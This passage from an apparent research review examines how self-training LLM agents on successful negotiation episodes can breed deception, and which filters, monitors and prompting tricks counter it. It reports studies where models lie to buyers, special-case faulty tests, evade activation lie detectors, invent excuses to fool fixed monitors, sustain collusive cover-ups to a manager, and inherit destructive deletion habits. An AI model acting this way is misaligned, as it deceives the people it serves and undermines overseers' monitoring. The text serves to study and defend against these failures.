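Applying the method to negotiations could be difficult. The clustering tends to produce groups of similar size, and Wang, Pham and colleagues found that it worked less well once more than 90% of solutions were cheating. A deceptive tactic that appears in 2% of episodes would create a similar imbalance in the other direction. The two clusters might then reflect a more common difference, such as whether the model was buying or selling.

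### Counting the other party's payoff

When a model negotiates deals, a developer can raise the standard for success by adding the other side's payoff to the model's own, as Liao, Tomlin and Klein did with their weight $\lambda$. This rewards deals that leave both sides well off, but the developer has to know what the deal was really worth to the other party, which is easy in a simulation and often hard elsewhere.

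If a lie raises the model's score by $g$ and lowers the other party's by $h$, the filter favours it whenever $g > \lambda h$. Suppose a car seller hides an accident, which raises the price by $500 and leaves the buyer with $2,000 of repairs. With $\lambda = 1$, the lie lowers the combined score by $2,000, since the extra $500 only moves from one party to the other. But if the seller invents a rival bidder and the buyer pays $500 more for the same car, the combined score doesn't change, so the filter neither favours nor penalises the lie. With any smaller $\lambda$, the filter favours it.

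Liao, Dong and colleagues (2022) describe an early test with two agents in *Conversational AI for Positive-sum Retailing under Falsehood Control*. (This is a different Liao from the one who studied Deal or No Deal.) The seller offers apples, bananas and oranges, and knows each fruit's quality and profit. The buyer knows only which fruit it likes. The seller's payoff is its profit plus the buyer's satisfaction, on the theory that a satisfied buyer comes back. The same fruit was best for both agents in 76% of scenarios; in the rest, the seller had a reason to mislead the buyer.

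The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on human conversations and then used reinforcement learning to improve its deals. A simple program counted one kind of lie, in which the seller wrongly called a fruit the best or worst. In 423 test conversations, the program found 18 such lies by human sellers and 32 by the model before reinforcement learning. At each of ten points during reinforcement learning, it found between 6 and 41, averaging 13.

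This may not be a real improvement, because the seller was also making fewer claims of this type. Across the ten checkpoints combined, 32% of these claims were false, compared with 39% before reinforcement learning and 31% for people. Counting the buyer's satisfaction therefore didn't make the seller's claims much more reliable. The study has no matching count for a seller rewarded only for profit, so it can't show whether the shared payoff helped a little or not at all.

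Sharing payoffs may do more for communication than for honesty. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* trained agents that could send each other symbols with no fixed meaning. Self-interested agents did not use these messages effectively, while agents that shared payoffs learned to negotiate well with them.

A larger weakness of a filter that adds up both agents' payoffs is that their deal can harm someone outside it. Two agents who agree to hide something from a regulator or an employer may both do very well, and the filter will select for such agreements.

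### Rejecting episodes that contain false statements

The most direct check is to discard any successful episode in which an auditor finds a false statement. The auditor needs the private facts and the full transcript. This rewards success without outright lies, but its usual failure is that it lets through every other kind of deception.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) contains a careful version of such an audit, for agents that may owe a customer some remedy. The auditor lists every factual claim the agent made and compares each with the company's policy. An invented fee or approval step counts as false however politely the agent describes it, and a true statement elsewhere doesn't excuse it. But the rules explicitly exclude steering, persistence and omission, so an agent would pass if it pushed a customer towards another option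 until they gave up, as long as it didn't invent anything.

Language models can do a lot within those limits. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three unfavourable facts about something, such as a financial product, and had them write summaries for a person deciding whether to accept it. Each model wrote one summary under neutral instructions and another as an employee of an institution that wanted the person to accept. All the facts were true within the scenario, and the models were not told to deceive anyone.

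The models changed the order and wording of the facts but almost never dropped the unfavourable ones. In the worst case, a model's coverage tilted towards the favourable side by about one fact in every 11 summaries. In pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable one came first 4 to 17 percentage points more often under the institution's instructions, depending on the model. All 12 models also used more favourable language, for example by writing that a cost was "just" $8,900. An audit for false statements would catch almost none of this, so the 5% in the table above may be too high. Comparing summaries with a neutral one may be a better audit, though it would have to distinguish slanting from ordinary enthusiasm.

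Liao, Dong and colleagues tried punishing false statements in their fruit market. They subtracted 2 from the seller's reward, more than it could gain from the best possible deal, whenever the program found a false "best" or "worst" claim. The program then found only two false claims across all ten checkpoints, but the seller had almost entirely stopped making such claims, true or false. It made 4 in total, compared with 409 without the penalty.

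The researchers then tried a smaller penalty and, separately, a small bonus to offset the penalty's effect on such claims. The seller started making the claims again at some checkpoints, so it had learned how often to make them, but it had learned very little about when they were true. With the smaller penalty, 26% of the claims were false, and with the bonus, 30% were, only slightly below the 32% without any penalty.

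A success filter might suppress a model's claims less, because it would keep the episodes with true claims for the model to imitate. But a model that doesn't connect its claims with the facts would learn from those episodes only to make such claims less often.

### Auditors that the model learns to evade

Another problem with fixed audits is that the model can find new kinds of deception during training. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this with a detector that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. The dataset has 65,000 questions to an assistant, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. Simulated raters preferred a lie to the truth unless the detector flagged it. The reward was 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.

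With those rewards, lying no longer earns more reward than honesty on average once the detector catches a third of lies. This assumes the model keeps telling the same lies. When Cundy and Gleave trained models with GRPO, which lets a model try out new answers, some evaded the detector and deceived in more than 85% of their answers. Others became honest, either because the detector caught enough lies or because a strong KL penalty kept the model close to where it started. With DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers, deception stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. Outcome-filtered self-training probably falls between GRPO and DPO, since the model writes new episodes each round but the filter can only select among them.

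The detector's settings also show why a filter can tolerate many false alarms. At its strictest setting it flagged almost no honest answers and caught about 35% of lies. When the researchers allowed it to flag a quarter of honest answers, it caught 99.8%. For a tactic with a success ratio of 3, the odds multiplier would be 1.95 at the first setting and less than 0.01 at the second. The developer would lose a quarter of the honest successes, but could replace them by sampling more. (The experiment used single answers to one user, so longer exchanges between agents might be harder to classify.)

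Another remedy is to train the monitor as well as the agent. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proved that training on feedback from people who see only part of what happened can produce deceptive behaviour. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by adding a monitor that sees the whole episode, including steps hidden from the evaluator. The monitor flags a specific deception and quotes the evidence, and a fixed verifier checks whether the evidence supports the claim. If it does, the monitor receives a reward and the agent receives a penalty.

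In one of their tests, the agent plays a professional who has a hidden motive or has made a mistake that only it knows about, and a user asks about it. These are the shares of answers that GPT-5.6 Sol classified as deceptive:

| Training | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 81% | 69% |
| Evaluator's reward only | 93% | 77% | 31% |
| Penalty from a fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 87% | 80% | 80% |
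| Penalty from a fixed monitor that cites evidence | 60% | 22% | 97% |
| Penalty from a monitor that learns alongside the agent | 6% | 9% | 7% |

With a fixed monitor that gave verdicts, deception fell early in training and then rose sharply, much as in the 20-round calculation. Agents learned to invent respectable motives, blame unrelated causes, or admit a deliberate act but call it an accident. Only the monitor that kept learning worked for all three models.

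In this test, training on the evaluator's reward alone cut the larger Qwen model's deception by more than half, which contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that such training drove deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks. The claim holds for a search task in which the agent had access to a forbidden tool that gave correct answers. There, training raised all three models' use of the tool from less than 1% of cases to more than 99%. Models trained with the learning monitor never used it, and they answered more questions without it than the untrained models did.

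The monitor's accusations also have to be accurate. Before accepting one, the verifier checked that the quoted evidence appeared in the episode. Without this check, the verifier approved about half of the unfounded accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time. An agent that is punished whether or not it uses the tool has no incentive to avoid it. The critics in Kenton and colleagues' study invented flaws for a similar reason.

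Li and colleagues applied the penalty in reinforcement learning, not in a success filter. A developer using a filter could do something similar by retraining the auditor between rounds. An auditor that caught a type of deception 5% of the time in one round might then catch it more often in the next.

### Asking the other party again

A buyer who has been misled often finds out eventually. A developer can wait until then to ask the buyer whether the deal was good, and keep only the episodes the buyer still approves of. This method doesn't require an auditor to define deception, but the developer does need to observe or simulate the outcome.

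*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a shopping assistant that knows the features of three products and answers a customer's questions. In ordinary training, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends. In hindsight training, a language model first simulates what happens after the purchase, and the customer then rates the conversation knowing whether the product met their needs. The simulation doesn't use the assistant's claims, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

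The researchers used reinforcement learning and DPO with simulated customers, then had 200 people shop with the resulting assistants. Utility in this table is −1 for a product that lacks what the customer needs, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product:

| Assistant trained on | Rating at once (out of 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Utility | Customers who regretted their decision |
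|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a success filter based on them would barely have distinguished between the assistants. A filter based on later ratings would have strongly favoured the more honest assistant. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings wrote that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none did.

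Feedback given in hindsight reflects only what the customer has learned by then. People in this study who bought nothing received no new information, so they would never have discovered a lie that put them off a good product. Buyers did not find out whether a cheaper product would have suited them, so the assistant could have overcharged them without losing their approval. Most buyers likewise never learn that the rival bidder was invented, so their feedback would not reflect that lie.

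A developer who also wants high payoffs may find that the two criteria conflict. *PieArena* (2026) analysed 3,270 negotiations between language models that ended in a deal that benefited both sides. The side that lied more tended to get a larger share of the gains, and the side with the better reputation score tended to get a smaller share. A typical difference in either measure was associated with a change of slightly less than two percentage points in that share. These are correlations, but they suggest that a filter for high payoffs would tend to discard the negotiators with the best reputations.

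### Winning against other opponents

A developer could require an approach to succeed with several listeners, which would filter out lies that work on only one. The choice of listeners matters more than the number. Suppose a lie succeeds 60% of the time and honesty 50%, and the filter keeps only approaches that succeed with two equally gullible buyers. If the buyers decide independently, the ratio of the lie's success rate to honesty's rises from 1.2 to 1.44, because each buyer adds another round of selection for the lie. If the second buyer is instead well informed and believes the lie only 20% of the time, while honesty still succeeds half the time, the ratio falls to $(0.6 \times 0.2)/(0.5 \times 0.5) = 0.48$, and the filter quickly eliminates the lie.

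Wang, Pham and colleagues used the same logic to identify cheating in their single-agent experiments. They counted a solution as genuine if the model still got the right answer when the hint was wrong. The equivalent test for a car seller would be to give the buyer the accident record and see whether the pitch still worked, since an honest sale shouldn't depend on the buyer not knowing the car's history.

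But some secrets are legitimate. A seller who declines, without lying, to reveal its lowest price will do worse against a buyer who already knows it, and the filter would count this against the seller as if it had lied. The developer therefore has to choose which facts to give the informed opponent. The developer can also show a written pitch to a new listener unchanged, but a model that negotiates in conversation has to hold a new one, and it might behave differently.

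Unfamiliar opponents may help even if they aren't better informed. In He and colleagues' hidden-role games, the deceiving side's gains didn't carry over to a new opponent, so a filter that required wins against both the familiar opponent and the new one would presumably have favoured that side's new tactics much less.

Opponents can also be better informed because they remember past behavior. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found that lies in a game about sustaining a shared resource became less effective when agents could see each other's past actions. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), models acting as merchants invented product attributes under six different honesty instructions, in 43% to 93% of cases when the aim was to win the sale. The only instruction that helped much warned them of a specific penalty to their reputation. It reduced fabrication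 to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but left two open-weight models at 72% and 81%. Episodes that continue over several deals would let a success filter register this kind of consequence, because it would fall within the same episode as the lie.

### Keeping good episodes that lost

A filter can also protect honesty by keeping some honest episodes that failed. Keeping a fraction $k$ of them raises the pass rate of honest episodes from $b$ to $b + k(1-b)$. If the tactic succeeds 60% of the time and honesty 50%, keeping a fifth of the honest failures raises the honest pass rate to 60% and removes the tactic's advantage.

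This does very little harm when honesty usually works. In that example, one honest training episode in six would be a loss. But if the rates are 15% and 5%, the filter has to keep only about one in ten honest losses, yet those losses make up two thirds of the honest episodes in the training set. The model would mostly be learning from failed attempts and might get worse at the task. Choosing the losses carefully would help, for example by keeping a good argument that failed because a teammate voted badly. Somebody then has to judge which arguments are good, and the model can learn to exploit that judge too.

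The method also depends on the auditor's ability to tell subtle deception from honest play. Without it, the filter will keep some of the deceptive losses as well. In the first example, the success ratio for subtle deception would then fall only from 1.2 to 1.13.

*Truthful Self-Play* (Ohsawa, 2021) proposed a related idea before self-training of language models became common. It adds a reward for truthful messages to self-play, using peer prediction, which scores an agent's report by comparing it with information from other agents. In principle, this could reward agents that tell the truth but lose, without an auditor who knows the facts. But agents could defeat it by coordinating on the same lie.

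### Teaching honesty from other examples

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, put seven language models under pressure in a simulated investment firm and gave them a tip about a secret merger. The models could trade on the tip illegally, hide the reason for the trade in their report to a manager, and deny it when the manager asked. Single agents did all three in 31% of runs, and teams of three agents did so in 62%. In each team, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and a third made the trade.

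These results rule out auditing the agents simply by asking them. Once a team had written a deceptive report, it kept up the deception under direct questioning 99.8% of the time. The agents were also all on the same side, so a filter that counted every team member's payoff would not have protected the manager.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on separate examples of honesty instead of filtering the teams' episodes. In these examples, none of which involved trading, an assistant discloses harmful instructions or admits to an earlier lie. This training reduced sustained deception by teams from 62% to 30%. In a second stage, each model wrote answers to more honesty prompts. The researchers then trained it to match the next-word probabilities that a copy of the smallest model in its family, already trained for honesty, assigned throughout those answers. This reduced the rate to 15%. Scores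 on three tests of general ability fell by at most 3.2 percentage points.

The remaining deception was concentrated where the pressure was greatest. When the scenario threatened the firm's survival, teams sustained a deception in 28% of runs, down from 87%. The second stage didn't always help. For one 8-billion-parameter model working in a team under a high risk of detection, the rate was 12% after the first stage and 14% after the second.

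A major practical advantage of honesty training is that nobody needs to know the private facts behind each episode. But Onyame and colleagues did not then train the teams for success, and honesty training by itself changes how often models deceive without changing how much deception helps them succeed. If deceptive runs succeeded 1.2 times as often as honest ones, a plain success filter would raise the deception rate from 15% back to about 60% in 12 rounds. A developer would probably have to repeat the honesty training between rounds, or combine it with an audit that lowers the success rate of deceptive runs relative to honest ones.

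## Why removing bad episodes may not remove the behaviour

Even if an auditor caught every lie, removing those episodes might not remove the behaviour. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating example from their training data, cheating stayed near zero. In other experiments, though, a behaviour became more common after training on data that contained no examples of it. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate whole transcripts, so the model can also learn from the reasoning that led to an honest answer, or from patterns of wording too subtle for an auditor to notice.

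### Cheating learned from honest answers

In 2025, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner made a language model cheat more often by training it only on answers without cheating. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each had several test cases, one of them wrong. For example, the model might have to write a function that finds the smallest of three numbers, while one test lists 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The function can pass that test only by treating it as a special case, which counts as cheating.

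The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. It cheated in 28% of its answers. They then sampled ten answers per problem, selected ones without cheating, and used a model judge and their own inspection to remove any cheating answers that remained. This left 146 honest answers, each with the reasoning the model had written before it.

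Finally, the researchers deleted the instruction about passing the tests and fine-tuned the model on these examples. It then cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. Deleting the instruction caused the increase, since training on honest answers with the instruction left in place made the model cheat less.

The researchers think the reasoning was responsible. Half of the honest answers mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In the example above, the model considered adding a special case for the faulty test and then wrote a correct function anyway. Such thoughts are a natural response to an instruction to pass the tests by any means. Training on them with that instruction removed teaches the model to consider cheating without being asked, and sometimes it will cheat.

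Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before training, cheated less. But every model cheated more when the researchers had deleted the instruction than when they had kept it. The honest answers seem to reduce cheating and the reasoning about cheating seems to increase it, with the net effect depending on how much the model cheated before training.

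Other researchers raised several objections when the results came out. One was that the judge might have missed some cheating. A manual check had found two or three such cases, which were removed, and the same effect had appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another was that filtering might favour problems where cheating is difficult and the closest an answer can get to it is talking about the tests. Choosing among ten answers per problem reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it, since even problems where cheating is easy will usually yield an honest answer.

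Training a model on a set of answers after deleting the prompt that produced them is an established way to make the model behave as if it still had the prompt. Some therefore thought the result unsurprising, but the researchers had first removed every answer that cheated as instructed, and it is surprising that the method still worked.

The most useful missing test would be to train on the code alone, without the reasoning. If cheating still rose, the reasoning couldn't be the explanation. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this test would be valuable. They also doubt that their mechanism explains why leading models cheat today, since developers don't normally tell a model to cheat and then hide the instruction.

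However, some developers do something similar for better reasons. In STaR's rationalisation step, they delete the right answer from the prompt before training the model on the reasoning that led up to it. The comparison is an inference, but the same mechanism could teach a model to settle on a conclusion before arguing for it. In a negotiation, a developer might tell a model playing the seller to close the deal by any means, then remove every transcript that contains a lie and delete the instruction from the rest. If the training data include the seller's private reasoning, as they did in El and Zou's experiment, the honest pitches could still teach the model to consider whether a lie would work.

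Filtering can also fail if the definition of a bad episode is too narrow. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) screened out every case of true cheating during reinforcement learning on a coding task, yet cheating still emerged in four of ten runs. The remaining data included failed attempts to cheat and correct solutions that also contained an attempt. Similarly, an audit of sales conversations that removed only the lies buyers believed would leave the unsuccessful lies in the data.

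### Traits that pass through harmless data

The cheating experiment left readable traces in the model's reasoning, but in subliminal learning, a model passes a trait to another model through data that show no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write number sequences. A "student", another copy of the same model, trained on those numbers and then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour also passed that on, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations.

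The usual explanation relies on the teacher and student sharing the same original weights. A trait changes the teacher's weights or internal state, which slightly alters everything it writes. When the student learns to reproduce those alterations, the easiest adjustment to its weights may also give it the trait. A student with different original weights would usually need a different adjustment, so the trait transfers much less reliably between model families.

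The effect also occurs with ordinary sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

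The student of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, but only 2 to 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, and the result for owls could have been due to chance. The effect was about as large when the paraphrased sentences insulted the animal. For example, training on paraphrases of claims that dolphins are vicious bullies still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18.1 points.

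Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found a similar effect with a dangerous habit instead of a harmless fondness for dolphins. They fine-tuned a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks where the right action was to delete something. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a word like "remove" or "purge" or named a destructive tool, and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

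The student was tested on tasks where it could delete something but didn't have to, such as dealing with a suspicious file. In one version, the student only wrote a plan. In another, it could investigate first, and its actions took effect in a simulated system. The control student had a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks, with reversible actions in place of destructive ones.

| Model | Plans that chose a destructive action first | Simulated episodes that ended in destruction |
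|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Control student | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The 35.5% is the average of three training runs (59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%), so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A language-model auditor didn't help. It found only one more suspicious plan among 1,200, and students trained without that plan still chose destructive actions in 41.8% of cases.

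The filter itself may have passed on some information about the teacher's habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, depending on the run, and for some tasks it removed every plan. Which tasks remained therefore depended partly on the habit, and checking transcripts one at a time can't detect this. But larger models lost much less data to the filter and still passed on the habit, so this can't be the whole explanation.

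One result from Dang and colleagues is more reassuring for negotiations. They trained a teacher to destroy things only after seeing a trigger phrase, and its students didn't inherit the habit at all. A seller that lies only to certain buyers also has a conditional habit, so its students might not inherit the lying either. The researchers caution that this teacher's habit was weaker to begin with, which could also explain the result.

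### How general is the effect?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In their experiments with number sequences, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

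How often the trait appeared also depended on the prompt. In one case, a student trained under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9%. A developer who trains a model under one prompt and deploys it under another might therefore never see the trait.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives some evidence that the effect is not limited to certain LoRA settings. Its students were versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that also handles images. Training on number sequences made the teacher's preferred answer about 48 times as likely at rank 8 and about 31 times as likely at rank 256. (These factors are geometric means, converted from published log-probabilities.) Students whose teacher preferred cats also generated cats more often than the original model, even when training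 updated all their weights.

The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. The task also seems to matter, because Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, which learned to delete files in Dang and colleagues' experiment. Subliminal learning is probably real but hard to predict, and a developer can't rule it out by inspecting the data.

### A model as its own teacher

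Subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share the same weights, and in outcome-filtered self-training they do, because they are the same model. The student therefore already has whatever traits the teacher has. A model that trains on a large, unfiltered sample of its own writing hardly changes, because on average the updates cancel out. So in self-training, subliminal learning can preserve a willingness to deceive, but it can't explain where it came from.

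Training on filtered episodes may preserve the behaviour a developer is trying to remove. If a model lies in 10% of its negotiations and an auditor removes all of those transcripts, a model that exactly reproduced the rest would never lie. But the model learns mainly from what is in the data rather than from what was removed, and the weights that produce its lies also predict its honest transcripts quite well. Training on those transcripts may therefore do very little to change whatever makes it lie.

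There are two situations in which self-training can give a model a trait it lacks. One is when the developer uses a special prompt to generate the data and then deletes the prompt. The teacher models in Gisler and colleagues' experiment preferred dolphins only because their prompt told them to, but the student models showed the same preference without the prompt. The same process might also have contributed to the cheating that Azarbal and colleagues found. It can't have been the only cause, since deleting the instruction also increased cheating in models that hadn't written the data, but the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written it.

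The other situation arises in methods like STaR, which restart from the original model each round. The original may be honest even if the model that wrote the latest data isn't honest. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how long a trait survives such restarts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it write number sequences, which they used to train a fresh copy. That copy wrote numbers for the next one, and so on for ten generations.

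The owl-trained model mentioned owls in every test answer, and the original model never did. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation but was still 21.1% in the tenth. These figures are averages over three chains, two of which the researchers chose partly because their teachers' output mostly passed the numbers-only filter. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activations still leaned in the direction associated with the trait. Testing under only one prompt may therefore miss a behaviour that the model could still show under another.

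### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

The cheating experiment suggests a way to protect a model by changing the prompts instead of the data. If deleting an instruction to cheat makes cheating spread, adding one during training might keep it from spreading. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They added a request for the unwanted behaviour to every training prompt, fine-tuned the model on the same flawed data, and left the request out when they used the model.

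*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains why this could work. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ under a normal prompt, $\pi(y \mid s)$ its probability when the prompt includes the instruction $s$, and $q(y)$ the answer's frequency in the training data. Then

$$\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y\mid s)} = \log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi(y)}.$$

The left-hand side is how much training has to change the model when the instruction is present. The last term is how much the instruction alone changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time under a normal prompt and 50% of the time when instructed to, and every training example shows cheating. Training then has to make cheating 100 times as likely without the instruction, but only twice as likely with it, so training with the instruction puts less pressure on the model to cheat in general.

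Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of flawed data. In one test, they trained a version of Qwen 2 entirely on programming solutions that cheated. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model did better than the original, presumably because it learned to write code properly without learning to cheat by default. The method also made models rely less on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. With most of the suitably worded instructions, it made them agree less with users' mistakes in mathematics.

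The fourth test most closely resembles learning manipulation from success. The researchers trained a model on 24,000 replies from Change My View, an online forum where people try to change each other's opinions, selecting replies that were both persuasive and toxic. They tested five training instructions to be mean or harassing. Four of them made the model less toxic under normal prompts than adding a safety instruction after training did. Its replies became slightly more persuasive, according to a model judge. However, people wrote the training replies, and harassment is much easier to describe in an instruction than subtle deception is.

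Instructions that made the untrained model misbehave more also tended to protect it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. But choosing the right instruction can still be difficult, because small changes in wording can have a large effect. In the mathematics task, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

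### Writing under one prompt and training under another

Inoculation starts with existing data. In self-training, the developer can also choose the prompt under which the model writes. Azarbal and colleagues used this in recontextualisation, which they developed at about the same time. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour, and then trains on them under a prompt that is more permissive. This is the reverse of their cheating experiment:

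| Method | Prompt when writing | Prompt in training | Effect on the bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect-labels experiment | Encourages it | Neutral | Rose in the main test |
| Inoculation prompting | None needed (existing data) | Encourages it | Usually fell |
| Recontextualisation | Discourages it, or neutral | More permissive | Usually fell |

In a test very close to outcome-filtered self-training, a version of Qwen3-8B went through three rounds of expert iteration with a reward for both good answers and flattery. Ordinary training made the model more sycophantic. Recontextualisation limited the increase and kept the answers about equally good, although the model became about 2% worse at following precise instructions.

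They also tested deception, using Cundy and Gleave's task, in which undetected lies earn the highest reward, and a detector that caught 70% of lies. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning for about 300 steps, then scored it with a corrected reward that gave deceptive answers zero. The model scored higher than with ordinary training when it generated answers under an instruction to be honest and was trained on them under either a neutral prompt or an instruction to lie. It also scored higher when it generated answers under a neutral prompt and was trained on them under an instruction to lie.

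The researchers later found that changing the prompts unintentionally made many answers fall outside the range the training algorithm accepts, so those answers had no influence on the model. Creating the same effect without the method, or using random prompts, gave comparable results. The deception experiment is therefore weak evidence that the choice of prompts protects honesty.

Recontextualisation also lost its advantage with a better detector. When the detector caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception and did slightly better than recontextualisation. A developer choosing between the two methods would want to know how good the detector is, but developers often don't know this.

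### When the behaviour comes back

If a model learns to misbehave only when asked, something that resembles the request may also trigger the misbehaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models to associate bad behaviour with an invented marker word. One model's misalignment score was 0.21 without a cue, 0.43 when the prompt mentioned a "simulation", and 0.51 when it mentioned "quarantine". Prompts that negated the original instruction often triggered the behaviour too.

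Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that a prompt was more likely to bring the behaviour back if it put the model in an internal state similar to the one produced by the inoculation prompt. Similar wording only partly predicted which prompts would do this, so checking for it isn't enough to find these triggers.

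*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a learned label that ordinary text can't easily imitate, to avoid accidental triggers. The method worked well against some kinds of cheating, but on the mathematics task that Wichers and colleagues used, models agreed with users' wrong answers more often than after standard inoculation. It also failed on the forum replies. These two tasks are the most similar to influencing another person.

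Another option is to penalise the model for changing its ordinary behaviour. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found that a behaviour learned under one prompt spreads more widely if that prompt puts the model in a state close to its default. They added a penalty that kept the model's responses under a reference prompt close to those it gave before training. In reinforcement learning, the penalty reduced cheating from 42–55%, depending on the prompt, to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains.

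None of these experiments tested a remedy on manipulation that a model had learned from episodes with other agents. A developer could try inoculation by adding an instruction such as "invent a rival bidder if it helps" to a sales agent's training transcripts, and leaving it out when the agent deals with real customers. But businesses will often tell a sales agent to close as many deals as it can, and that instruction might be similar enough to the one used in training to make the agent invent bidders again.
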